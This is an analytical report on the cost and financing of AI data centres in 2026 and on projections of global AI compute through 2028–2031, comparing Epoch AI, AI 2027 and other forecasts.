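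## Money as a limit

Building a gigawatt of AI capacity costs about $38 billion, and companies are on course to spend roughly $900 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. The largest technology companies used to fund this spending with cash from their businesses, but that cash no longer covers it all, so growth now depends partly on lenders and shareholders. They have supplied the money so far, but the cost would rise to about 2% of world output in 2028 and 5% in 2030 if compute additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year.

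### What a gigawatt costs

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives the $38 billion figure for a typical US hyperscaler's site with 1 GW of IT power, full of Nvidia's GB200 systems. Running it costs another $0.9 billion a year. To add the two together, Epoch AI spreads the purchase price over the life of the equipment and includes a return on the money tied up. Each dollar of servers or networking then costs 24 cents a year, and each dollar of building 13 cents, because buildings last longer. The total is $8.5 billion a year, of which servers make up 60%. Those figures imply roughly this split:

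| Part | Up-front cost | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Servers, including the chips | $21 billion | $5.1 billion |
| Networking | $3 billion | $0.7 billion |
| Building, cooling and electrical equipment | $14 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Running costs | None | $0.9 billion |
| Total | $38 billion | $8.5 billion |

Electricity accounts for about $0.6 billion of the running costs, but the equipment that delivers it costs much more up front. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* cites Bernstein's analysts, who attribute about 15% of a site's cost to generators, transformers and backup power supplies, which would be $5.7 billion here. Epoch AI's older estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt includes the same $14 billion for everything except computing hardware, so it differs from the newer one only in the price of the hardware.

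A gigawatt of GB200s provides about 1.21 million H100e. Each H100e therefore costs about $31,400 to install and $7,000 a year to own and run. A year of capex converts into compute as follows:

new H100e = capex × share spent on AI ÷ cost per H100e

The five hyperscalers plan to spend about $820 billion in 2026. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025) put the AI share at about 75%. That share of the spending would buy 19.6 million H100e, close to the 20.6 million they would get if they took 71% of the year's expected chip sales. The match is partly luck, because some of the money pays for buildings that will open later, while Google and Amazon get their own chips for less than Nvidia charges.

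Epoch AI estimates that the computing performance a dollar of chip spending buys has risen by about 49% a year since 2023, after inflation, with a 90% range of 36% to 66%. It rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to $196 billion of chip purchases in 2025, or about $15,000 for each H100e sold, which is only about half of what it costs to install one.

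### Spending in 2026 and plans for 2027

The newsletter Understanding AI (2026) puts the five hyperscalers' capital spending at $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 118% from a year earlier. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) counts over $210 billion for the four other than Oracle, up 84%. The growth rates probably differ because some counts include equipment that companies acquire through finance leases, which require little cash at signing.

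Fitzgerald also tracks how the companies' plans for the year have grown. The quarterly figures below come from a Financial Times report summarised in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Free cash flow is the cash a business brings in minus its capex.

| Company | 2026 capex plan in January | Plan in October | Third-quarter capex | Third-quarter free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
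| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $75.8 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | Over $50 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | Over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion | $45.2 billion | +$18.6 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | $35 billion | −$2.1 billion |

Oracle plans to spend about $92.5 billion in its financial year ending in May 2027, according to *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026). SpaceX expects to spend $278 billion in 2027, more than any of the four plans for 2026.

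Moody's expects the five hyperscalers and CoreWeave to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027, according to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* (2026). TrendForce forecasts spending of $957 billion in 2026 and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). TrendForce's forecast is higher than Moody's because it also covers four Chinese companies.

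In the first nine months of 2026, the five hyperscalers' capex equalled 2.3% of US GDP, up from 1.33% in 2025. Understanding AI finds no 20th-century precedent for infrastructure investment on that scale and compares it with the railway boom after the Civil War. Some of the money goes abroad or to ordinary cloud services. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers only US investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking, which it puts at 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share.

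### How companies pay for it

The five hyperscalers spent $556.9 billion on capital expenditure (capex) in the first nine months of 2026, more than the $542.9 billion in cash that their operations generated. A year earlier, they had $143.5 billion left over after capex. Capex had last exceeded operating cash flow in 2011, according to the Reuters analysis in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026).

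Epoch AI had predicted in June that capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter, because capex was growing 70% a year and operating cash flow 23%. It expected this to happen at Google in early 2027 and at Meta in the third quarter of 2027, but it had happened at both by the third quarter of 2026. Capex also exceeds operating cash flow at Amazon and Oracle, so Microsoft is the only one of the five where it doesn't.

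The companies have several ways to cover the gap:

- **Cutting payments to shareholders.** The five spent $13.6 billion on buying back their own shares in the first nine months of 2026, down 83% from a year earlier. There is little left to cut.
- **Bonds.** Hyperscalers now issue 10% of the world's investment-grade bonds, up from less than 1% in 2024, according to International Monetary Fund (IMF) figures in The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*.
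- **Share sales.** Google planned to raise $85 billion and Meta about $95 billion. New shares don't have to be repaid, but they dilute existing owners' stakes.
- **Leases.** A developer borrows to build a data centre, and the technology company pays rent for up to 30 years. The five have signed about $1.3 trillion of leases that haven't started yet, according to Al Bayan's *شركات كبرى تتعهد بـ 3 تريليونات دولار للذكاء الاصطناعي*.
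- **Loans secured on chips.** CoreWeave borrows against its GPUs and customer contracts. If it can't pay, lenders can take the chips.

None of the five is close to running out of money. Meta still had over $82 billion in cash and marketable securities in October, according to *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026). Moody's thinks most of the five can take on more debt, but warns that rising borrowing costs could eventually slow their spending.

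Smaller companies have less room to borrow. Au's *The AI boom is showing signs of a bubble* reports that yields on some CoreWeave bonds reached around 15% in October, which suggests that investors doubted the company could repay all the bonds.

### How Anthropic financed its chips

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines whether a lab can build on this scale without a hyperscaler's income. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan while its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. By August 2026, Epoch AI could trace nearly $50 billion of debt that other companies had arranged for the plan.

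About $34.5 billion of it pays for more than 1 GW of TPU systems under a Broadcom-backed lease. The company that owns the systems borrows the money in about 16 stages as they arrive. Anthropic's lease payments over five years repay the lenders, who fall into three groups:

| Debt | Amount | Interest rate | Does Broadcom cover losses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, senior | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
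| A2, senior | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B, junior | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the equipment sold. Lenders in the two senior groups get the proceeds first, and Broadcom covers their remaining losses, up to a reported $29 billion. The 2.75-point gap between A2 and B saves $660 million a year on $24 billion. Broadcom's promise accounts for only part of that saving, because A2 lenders are also repaid first.

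The other $15.2 billion pays for five data centres with 1.43 GW of IT power. The cloud company Fluidstack rents the sites from their owners and provides the capacity to Anthropic, and Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack defaults. At one site, Lake Mariner in New York State, lenders still wanted 7.75% interest. Epoch AI thinks the rate reflected the risk of construction delays and the limits on Google's guarantee.

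Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the first obstacle to growth at the leading labs. Anthropic's case is good evidence of this for 2026, since lenders committed much of the money before its revenue took off. Forkast reported that lenders were discussing a second deal of about $36 billion in August.

The first deal is weaker evidence about whether much larger sums can be raised. Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 GW by 2028. At the first deal's price, the equipment alone would cost nearly $700 billion. Lenders put up only $4.5 billion without Broadcom's protection, and Broadcom can't back an unlimited amount. Investors have also become more cautious since August. Understanding AI reports that OpenAI's latest funding round raised $11 billion, while the company had hoped for $30 billion.

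### Is it a bubble?

People who call the build-out a bubble argue that AI products don't earn enough to pay for it. Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* cites a calculation by David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia that the industry needed $600 billion a year in revenue, when it was earning perhaps $50 billion to $100 billion.

OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew from $30 billion a year at the start of 2026 to $105 billion a year in August, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). These figures are run rates, which scale up recent revenue to a full year. The total is slightly inflated because Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

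Exponential View, a research firm cited by You and Bye, estimated that the whole generative AI industry had revenue of $175 billion a year as of June, with double counting removed. About 25 million H100e were running then. At $7,000 a year each, they cost about $175 billion, so revenue roughly matched the cost of the hardware. This comparison slightly overstates how well revenue covered costs, because older chips cost more per H100e and revenue also has to pay for staff. But many of the chips were running search and advertising, whose revenue is not included in the $175 billion.

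By the end of 2026 companies will have bought about 49 million H100e in total, and this hardware will cost about $340 billion a year. Exponential View's October figure for AI revenue is $345 billion, 4.2 times the figure a year earlier. The October figure is so far above the June estimate that it probably covers more kinds of revenue, so it may not show that the industry is still breaking even on hardware.

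Anthropic, for example, needs its revenue to keep growing to meet its spending commitments. Its revenue run rate was $81 billion in October. Exponential View calculates that growth of 2% a month through 2030 would cover its costs. At that rate, Anthropic would take in about $570 billion in total by the end of 2030. Francis (2026), in *Is there an AI bubble?*, reports that about half of the $895 billion in commitments in Anthropic's amended filing falls due by then. Those payments would take nearly 80% of the revenue, compared with the roughly 60% that went to compute in the third quarter of 2026. Growth of 3% a month would keep the share near 60%.

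Anthropic's actual growth is much faster but has slowed. Revenue rose 147% in the second quarter and about 45% in the third, to $17 billion. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) explains that demand exceeded the capacity Anthropic had reserved, so it bought $5 billion of short-term compute at much higher prices. This suggests that the company was short of compute rather than customers. But Understanding AI cites data from the payments company Ramp in which the share of businesses paying for Anthropic's products has barely risen since July, so more of the growth has to come from existing customers.

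**How fast chips lose value.** Epoch AI's estimated annual cost of $8.5 billion per gigawatt rises to about $13 billion if computing equipment lasts only three years, and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. A chip can lose its value while it still works, because newer ones do more for the same money. If rental prices fell as fast as performance per dollar has risen, a five-year-old chip would earn only 14% of its original rent. But rents rose about 30% in early 2026 because compute was scarce. Owners could see rents fall sharply if supply catches up with demand.

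Some suppliers finance their own customers. An IMF review described in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) covers 14 such deals since 2023, which involved $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion in promised future revenue. Nvidia has also agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for sites that an OpenAI affiliate will use, according to The Indian Express' *As Jensen Huang leaves Nvidia*. If OpenAI ran short of money, Nvidia could lose a customer and have to cover those payments at the same time.

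Foroohar, in *This is the problem with the circular AI economy*, puts Nvidia's vendor financing at just under $700 billion and compares it with $1.3 billion of leasing debt at Cisco, which lent to internet companies before the crash of 2001. The comparison exaggerates the difference because Nvidia's support also includes equity stakes and promises to buy cloud services. Headline figures can also shrink. Francis notes that the $600 billion of Nvidia financing for OpenAI reported in July became the $105 billion guarantee in August.

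Supplier financing can inflate chip orders, but it can't easily explain why other businesses are paying so much more for AI. The 2026 figures are therefore evidence against the claim that demand is mostly artificial. A crash is still possible, because companies have signed contracts they can pay for only if their revenue rises a lot.

### The price of continued growth

If compute additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year and each dollar buys 49% more computing every year, spending has to grow by

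2.5 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 1.68 times a year

Installing the 29 million H100e that chip companies are likely to sell in 2026 would cost about $910 billion, at $31,400 each. JPMorgan forecasts $900 billion of AI infrastructure spending that year. The table is based on world output of about $125 trillion in 2026, growing 3% a year after inflation. All amounts are in 2026 dollars.

| Growth in compute additions | Gain in performance per dollar | Spending in 2028 | Share of world output | Spending in 2030 | Share of world output |
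|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× a year | 49% a year | $2.6 trillion | 1.9% | $7.2 trillion | 5.1% |
| 2.5× a year | 36% a year | $3.1 trillion | 2.3% | $10.4 trillion | 7.4% |
| 2.5× a year | 66% a year | $2.1 trillion | 1.6% | $4.7 trillion | 3.3% |
| 2× a year | 49% a year | $1.6 trillion | 1.2% | $3.0 trillion | 2.1% |

The share in 2026 is about 0.7%. The first row implies $1.5 trillion in 2027, in line with TrendForce's forecast, so companies' near-term plans are roughly on this path. The later figures could easily be too low because they assume that buildings and power equipment get cheaper per H100e as fast as chips do. Much of the 49% also came from the single switch to Blackwell, and memory prices are due to more than double in 2027.

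If three-quarters of the spending went to the United States, that share would equal nearly 6% of US output in 2028 and about 15% in 2030. At today's ratio of yearly cost to purchase price, owning and running everything bought from 2026 to 2030 would cost about $3.7 trillion a year by the end of 2030. To cover that cost, revenue would have to grow about 1.8-fold a year, reaching nearly 11 times the October 2026 run rate. That is far slower than its growth in 2026, but hardly any industry has sustained such growth at this size. The consultancy Bain, cited by Francis, estimates that today's uses of AI could bring in only $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion a year by 2031.

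Money is unlikely to hold back the chips due in 2027, since companies have already ordered most of them. It could become the tightest limit between 2028 and 2030, or sooner if AI revenue stops growing while the leases and loans signed in 2026 still have years to run.

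## How future compute is projected

Forecasters project the world's AI compute in three main ways: they extend past growth, multiply expected chip production by the expected improvement in each chip, or estimate several limits and take the lowest. Starting from the same stock at the end of 2026, these methods give between about 185 million and 300 million H100e at the end of 2028. Their results for 2027 are nearly the same, so almost all of the difference arises in 2028.

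### Three projections from one starting point

Chip companies will have sold a total of about 49 million H100e by the end of 2026, 29 million of them in that year, if sales in the second half keep growing as they have since 2024.

The simplest method assumes that growth continues. Additions have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so companies would sell about 73 million H100e in 2027 and 181 million in 2028:

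49 + 73 + 181 ≈ 300 million H100e

The result depends heavily on which years the trend is fitted to, and also on the starting date. Epoch AI's earlier figure of 3.3-fold growth, fitted to data since 2022, would give 460 million from the same start. In August 2026, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues of The New York Times reported that the world was on pace for about 200 million H100e by the end of 2028, with the total doubling every nine months from 20 million "today". But 20 million was the total at the end of 2025, and four doublings from then give 320 million. Starting from 20 million in August 2026 gives about 175 million, so the Times's figure may be lower because it treated the end-of-2025 total as current.

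Another method looks at what factories can make. Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI, splits growth into two parts. Dean expected packaging and memory capacity to double every year. He divided that by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make, which left growth of about 1.65-fold a year in the total area of AI chips. He expected each square millimetre to do 1.35 times as much computing every year. Together these give 2.23-fold growth in additions, or 65 million H100e in 2027. After 2027, Dean thought a shortage of processor wafers would slow the growth in chip area to about 1.25-fold, which gives 109 million H100e in 2028:

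49 + 65 + 109 ≈ 220 million H100e

Without that slowdown, the total would be about 260 million.

The lowest-ceiling method also includes limits outside the chip factories. A calculator from a Stanford course uses the rule that usable compute grows only as fast as its most limiting input allows. According to the course, suppliers of the scarcest input can also charge the most, so forecasters can use prices to check which limit is tightest.

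For the world as a whole, all four limits translate into gigawatts of IT power that companies could add in a year:

| Limit | 2027 | 2028 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 37 GW | 46 GW | Output in 2026 (25 GW), plus 47% as memory makers plan, then 25% as Dean assumes |
| Sites | 37 GW | 33 GW | US construction starts in the year to October 2026, then starts at the rate of the third quarter of 2026 |
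| Power | 42 GW | 42 GW | SemiAnalysis's forecast of data-centre electricity use |
| Money | 39 GW | 53 GW | $1.5 trillion, then an assumed $2 trillion, at $38 billion per gigawatt |

The row for sites assumes that the United States keeps receiving 78% of new compute. The row for power starts from a forecast, reported by Satariano and colleagues, that the power used by the world's data centres will quadruple from 64 GW in 2025 by the end of 2030, an average increase of 38 GW a year. If AI accounts for all of that increase and the sites run at 70% load, it corresponds to 42 GW of new IT power. The money figures may be too low because they come mostly from a forecast for the largest cloud companies. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) notes that hyperscaler capex excludes private companies and most firms outside the United States.

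Chips and sites set the lowest limit in 2027, and sites alone do so in 2028. A gigawatt of GB300s provides 1.14 million H100e, and Meta's Hyperion site should get about 2.2 million from each gigawatt in 2028. Using 1.7 million for 2027 and 2.2 million for 2028, the additions are 63 million and 73 million H100e:

49 + 63 + 73 ≈ 185 million H100e

| Method | Added in 2027 | Added in 2028 | Stock at the end of 2028 |
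|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the trend | 73 million | 181 million | About 300 million |
| Chip output × chip improvement | 65 million | 109 million | About 220 million |
| Lowest ceiling | 63 million | 73 million | About 185 million |

The trend projection of 181 million H100e for 2028 looks too high. At 2.2 million H100e per gigawatt, it would require 82 GW of new IT power in one year, about twice what each limit other than money would allow.

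The lowest-ceiling projection could easily be too low, because companies respond to shortages by paying more, building their own power plants or using less memory per chip. All four estimates also contain errors, and choosing the lowest tends to select one that is too low. But the ceilings could also be too high. If AI data centres add only the 22 GW of facility power a year that the IEA expects, the stock would reach 115 million H100e.

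A projected total of about 110 million H100e at the end of 2027 is fairly well supported, since most of the chips and buildings are already on order or under construction. For 2028, 185 to 220 million seems more likely than 300 million.

### Epoch AI's ceilings for 2030

The best-known use of the lowest-ceiling method is Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, from 2024. It covers the largest possible training run, so its results aren't directly comparable with a world stock. Its middle estimates for 2030 are:

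| Limit | Largest training run |
|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Chips | 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Training data | 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Delay | 3 × 10³¹ FLOP |

Delay limits training because a run includes many steps that have to happen one after another, so above some size a run can't finish in time however many chips it uses. All four estimates have wide ranges. For power, a single site of 1 to 5 GW would support 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and a network of sites could support several times more.

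Epoch AI's middle estimate is lowest for power, so it concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible by 2030. That is as far beyond GPT-4 in training compute as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-2, and about 400 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest known run. To reach that size by the end of 2030, the largest run would have to grow about threefold a year from Grok 4's release, well below the fivefold trend. The forecast is still within reach if that trend continues, though nobody outside the labs knows the size of the largest runs of 2026.

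Whether power or chips will limit growth first looks less certain than it did in 2024. Epoch AI expected it to be power, but in 2026 chips were scarcer. Developers got around some grid delays by using gas turbines, while memory makers couldn't expand production nearly as fast. Power could still be the tighter limit by 2030.

### The largest supercomputer

Pilz and colleagues extended the trends in their data to June 2030. The leading AI supercomputer would then have two million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware, draw 9 GW and perform 2 × 10²² operations per second at 16 bits. They started from Colossus, which in March 2025 had 200,000 chips, cost $7 billion in hardware and drew about 300 MW. Hardware cost had been growing 1.9-fold a year, and power had been doubling every 13 months.

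Their trends also imply values for late November 2026, which the largest site has already passed:

| Measure | Trend from March 2025 | Colossus 2, late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 980,000 H100e | 1,475,000 H100e |
| Chips | 450,000 | About 580,000 if all are Blackwells |
| Hardware cost | $21 billion | About $30 billion |
| Facility power | 910 MW | About 1,740 MW |

The trend's projections were too low on every measure. The trend covered 2019 to early 2025, when computing power doubled every nine months, but in Epoch AI's more recent figures it doubles every seven. The actual values for chips and cost are rough conversions from computing power and IT power. It is also unclear whether Colossus 2 can use all its chips for a single training run, which was the use Pilz and colleagues had in mind.

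The site's lead over the trend will probably shrink in 2027, because few larger sites will be ready. But if Meta's Hyperion opens on schedule, it will have 3.7 million H100e in January 2028, compared with 2.7 million on the trend line.

The power forecast agrees with a later one from Epoch AI and the electricity research institute EPRI, who expect the largest single training runs of 2030 to draw 4 to 16 GW. This is only weak confirmation, since both forecasts extrapolate from much the same historical growth.

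### AI 2027 and its revisions

Dean made his forecast in April 2025, when he put the world's stock at 10 million H100e. He expected it to grow tenfold by the end of 2027. Two of the three year-ends it covers have now arrived or nearly arrived:

| Measure | Dean's forecast | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | 20 million |
| Stock, end of 2026 | 40 million H100e | About 49 million |
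| Power of AI data centres, end of 2025 | 15 GW | About 30 GW |
| AI data-centre spending, 2026 | $600 billion | About $900 billion |
| Stock, end of 2027 | 100 million H100e | 110 to 120 million on present plans and trends |

The computing forecast was good but somewhat low. The power forecast was off by a factor of two, mainly because Dean assumed that each H100e added in 2025 would need 750 watts including cooling. A GB200 needs more than that even before cooling, and an H100 needs nearly twice as much. The latest estimate may slightly overstate what was running, because Epoch AI calculates power from chips sold and extrapolated some sales for the last quarter of 2025.

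Dean also underestimated the cost. He expected an H100e to cost $20,000 in 2026, but installing one in a new hyperscaler site costs about $31,400. Companies are therefore spending about 50% more than he forecast but getting only about 16% more new computing power.

Another of Dean's assumptions now looks too optimistic. He thought a wafer shortage was very unlikely to hold back AI chips before 2028, and that they would use at most about 40% of TSMC's 3 nm and 5 nm capacity in 2027. Analysts now expect AI to take 86% of the 3 nm wafers that year. The two percentages cover different factories and products, but AI chip production has much less room to expand under the newer forecast.

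His forecast for the leading lab has been close so far. He expected its share of the world's compute to grow 1.5-fold a year from 5% at the end of 2024, which implies 7.5% at the end of 2025. OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e by then, or 8.7% of the total for all the chips sold.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, has since lowered its long-range forecast. Europe 2031 reports that the group had expected 435 GW of AI compute in 2030, and an earlier draft of Europe 2031 gave the revised figure as 300 GW. The group made the cut even though the early years had turned out higher than expected, because it now thinks a shortage of EUV machines will matter more.

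### Europe 2031's regional forecast

Europe 2031 follows the revised view. It starts with about 30 GW at the beginning of 2026 and reaches 373 GW in 2031, as annual growth falls from 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold. It assumes an increase of 36 GW in 2026. The chips on course to be sold that year need about 33 GW of facility power, so this assumption looks about right if most of them start running soon.

As a check, the forecasters compared their total with what EUV machines could produce. They expect about 700 machines by 2031, enough to make a total of 780 to 870 GW of AI compute from 2026 to 2031. If half of the machines' capacity goes to AI chips, the limit is 390 to 430 GW, just above the forecast. The 50% share is an assumption, and a much lower share would put the limit below the forecast.

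The 2031 forecast gives the United States slightly under 70% of compute, China about 15%, Europe a little over 5%, and the rest of the world 11%. Europe's share briefly rises to 8% in 2028 as several large projects open. The forecast for Europe assumes that companies will build most of what they have announced, which is generous because many announced projects never start.

China's National Energy Administration expects the country's data centres to use 91 GW by 2030, up from 19 GW in 2025, according to Satariano and colleagues. If the world has about 300 GW of AI compute in 2030, a 15% share for China would be 45 GW, about half of the expected 91 GW.

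### Spending and lead times

Some spending forecasts have held up well. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release in March 2023, in line with Epoch AI's earlier projection. Other forecasts are hard to judge because they measure different things. The market researcher IDC expects AI infrastructure investment to pass $1 trillion in 2029, while Goldman Sachs expects AI investment to pass that mark in 2026.

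A more pessimistic forecast has been wrong so far. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argued that every tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds about a year between planning a project and using the result. Renting a few thousand chips takes almost no time, and buying tens of thousands takes about half a year. Building a data centre takes one to two years, and building a new leading-edge chip factory takes four to five. Investors who want to see a return before paying for the next step would have to wait longer each time. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay it until about 2035.

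Instead, spending sped up. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimated that compute spending was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Investors didn't wait for each step to pay off, as the early loans for Anthropic's build-out showed. The labs could also rent from companies that had started building years earlier. The lead times are real, though, and the argument may apply better from 2028, when more growth will have to come from new factories.

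Most of the forecasts that have been wrong so far were too low, which is a reason to be careful with pessimistic forecasts for the next year or two. But all of these forecasts cover the same boom, so we can't infer much from them about how forecasters would do in a downturn.

### How much room the leading labs have left

OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 18% of the world's running compute at the end of 2025 with a one-quarter deployment lag, or 24% with a two-quarter lag. Both have been growing faster than the world. Such growth can't continue indefinitely, because their combined share can't pass 100%:

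share after *t* years = starting share × (labs' growth ÷ world's growth)^*t*

In May 2026, Epoch AI worked through an example in which the two labs start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world triples its own. Their share grows by a third each year, doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% in five. But the world's stock grew only 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, and at that rate the room runs out much sooner:

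| End of year | World grows 3× a year | World grows 2.6× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20% | 20% |
| 2026 | 27% | 31% |
| 2027 | 36% | 47% |
| 2028 | 47% | 73% |
| 2029 | 63% | Over 100%, so impossible |
| 2030 | 84% | Impossible |

If the world's AI computing power grows 2.6-fold a year and the two labs' grows fourfold, the labs would reach 80% of the world total early in 2029 and need every AI chip in the world by that autumn. If the labs' computing power grows 3.5-fold a year instead, they would reach 80% in the second half of 2030.

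The figures for 2026 are plausible. Outside forecasts put each lab at 5 to 6 GW at the end of the year, which is at most about 11 to 13 million H100e for the two combined. About 39 million should be running worldwide by then, so their combined share would be between a quarter and a third.

In practice, OpenAI and Anthropic will have to slow down before they reach 80% of the world's compute. Google and Meta own about a third of it. If they kept all of that for themselves, OpenAI and Anthropic would be using all of the remaining two-thirds in late 2028 at the faster pace. Other labs and businesses also want chips.

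Training runs have a little more room to grow than the labs' total compute, because a lab can put a larger share of its chips into one run. If a lab has 10% of the world's compute and uses a third of that for its largest run, the run takes 3.3% of the world's compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year while the world's stock grows 2.6-fold, and the length and efficiency of runs stay constant, the run's share would nearly double every year and reach 25% in about three years. A lab with half the world's compute would then need to use half its chips for the run.

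After that, frontier training compute can grow only as fast as the total supply, about 2.5-fold a year on current trends. Labs can delay the slowdown by devoting a larger share of their chips to training or by using lower-precision arithmetic, but both methods have limits.

Supply could instead grow faster. If the computing power added each year grew fourfold annually and each dollar bought 49% more computing every year, spending would have to rise 2.7-fold a year. From $900 billion in 2026, it would reach about $6.5 trillion in 2028 and $17 trillion in 2029, or 13% of world output. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be possible only if AI greatly sped up the economy.

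Suppliers would also have to agree to expand. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* argues that, at normal profit margins, many data-centre component factories pay off only if AI demand lasts 10 to 30 years. Gas turbine makers remember expanding in the early 2000s just before demand collapsed. Hyperscalers could guarantee to cover suppliers' losses if demand fell. Chips make up 60% to 70% of a data centre's cost, so hyperscalers could afford to pay even a large premium on everything else.

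### What could change the projections

The lowest-ceiling projection of about 185 million H100e at the end of 2028 makes a useful baseline for comparing shocks. Each row changes one assumption:

| Scenario | Stock at the end of 2028 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 185 million H100e |
| Chip production in Taiwan stops at the start of 2028 | About 135 million |
| AI spending stays at its 2026 level | About 155 million |
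| AI spending halves after 2026 | About 100 million |
| Governments limit the size of training runs | 185 million if demand for inference holds up |
| AI removes the construction limit | About 205 million |

After a disruption in Taiwan, chips already in production would keep coming out for about 16 weeks, adding roughly 22 million H100e in 2028 instead of 73 million. With the total stock nearly fixed, labs could then grow only by taking compute from other users. Rental prices would probably rise sharply.

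**A fall in investment** would slow the stock's growth less than headlines might suggest, because the same money buys more computing power each year. The table assumes that computing per dollar keeps rising 49% a year. If it rose 30% a year instead, which is closer to the long-run rate, level spending would give about 135 million H100e and halved spending about 90 million. A long slump would slow growth more after 2028, because suppliers would cancel factories and need years to restart.

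A legal cap on training compute would, once training runs reached it, stop the largest run from growing even if the total stock of compute kept growing. With a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, for example, 500,000 H100-equivalents running in 8-bit arithmetic at 30% utilisation would reach the limit in 39 days. Labs could use the rest of their compute to serve customers or run experiments, unless the law restricted those too.

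The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in 2026, describes a much broader limit. In its scenario, which is a recommendation rather than a prediction, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox report that economic output would still roughly double every year under the deal, so demand for chips could stay high even under strict limits on AI development. But some investors pay for data centres because they expect much better models, and a limit could make them spend less.

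**Faster design and construction.** Dean expected AI to help labs design specialised chips by 2027, but raised the average chip's efficiency by only about 9% to account for this. Faster construction would matter more in 2028, when sites are the tightest limit in the baseline. Even with faster construction, power would limit growth to 42 GW a year, and if power were plentiful, chips would limit it to 46 GW. AI would have to speed up several industries at once to bring the stock back to the trend projection of 300 million. Epoch AI considers it possible but very speculative that robots and automated design could shorten lead times.

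### Would slower compute growth stop AI progress?

Epoch AI sees no reason to expect AI progress to stop if compute growth slows around 2029. The stock of computing power would keep growing for years even with flat spending, chips would keep improving, and labs could still train new models with the compute they had. If better algorithms also keep cutting the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year, fivefold annual growth in training compute has the effect of fifteenfold growth. Slowing compute growth to 2.5-fold would halve that to 7.5-fold, which is still very fast.

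Users might notice a compute shortage less than labs do. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* expects the best models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones. It argues that efficiency is improving fast enough that those smaller models will soon match today's best.

But Epoch AI argues that better algorithms also depend on compute, because researchers with less of it would run fewer or smaller experiments and find fewer improvements. If slower compute growth also cut algorithmic gains from threefold to twofold a year, the combined rate would fall from 15 to 5, rather than to 7.5. The twofold figure is an illustration, since nobody has measured this effect well.

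AI systems that do research could make the shortage of experimental compute worse, because more AI researchers would compete for the same chips. In Dean's projection for 2027, the leading lab uses only 5% to 10% of its compute to run its AI researchers and 35% for their experiments. But AI researchers might choose better experiments and so learn more from each one.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts suggest that compute growth isn't decisive over the next few years. Its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) moved the expected dates for advanced AI slightly earlier, even though the group now expects slower compute growth than it did in 2025. But most of that slowdown comes late in the decade, so a group that expects the key advances before then has little reason to push its dates back.

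The effect of slower compute growth on AI progress depends mainly on whether researchers can find improvements in small experiments that still work in large models. If they can, a lab whose compute stock grows slowly could keep advancing quickly. However, final training runs took less than a quarter of R&D compute spending at each of the three developers with published estimates, which suggests that finding improvements already takes far more compute than using them.
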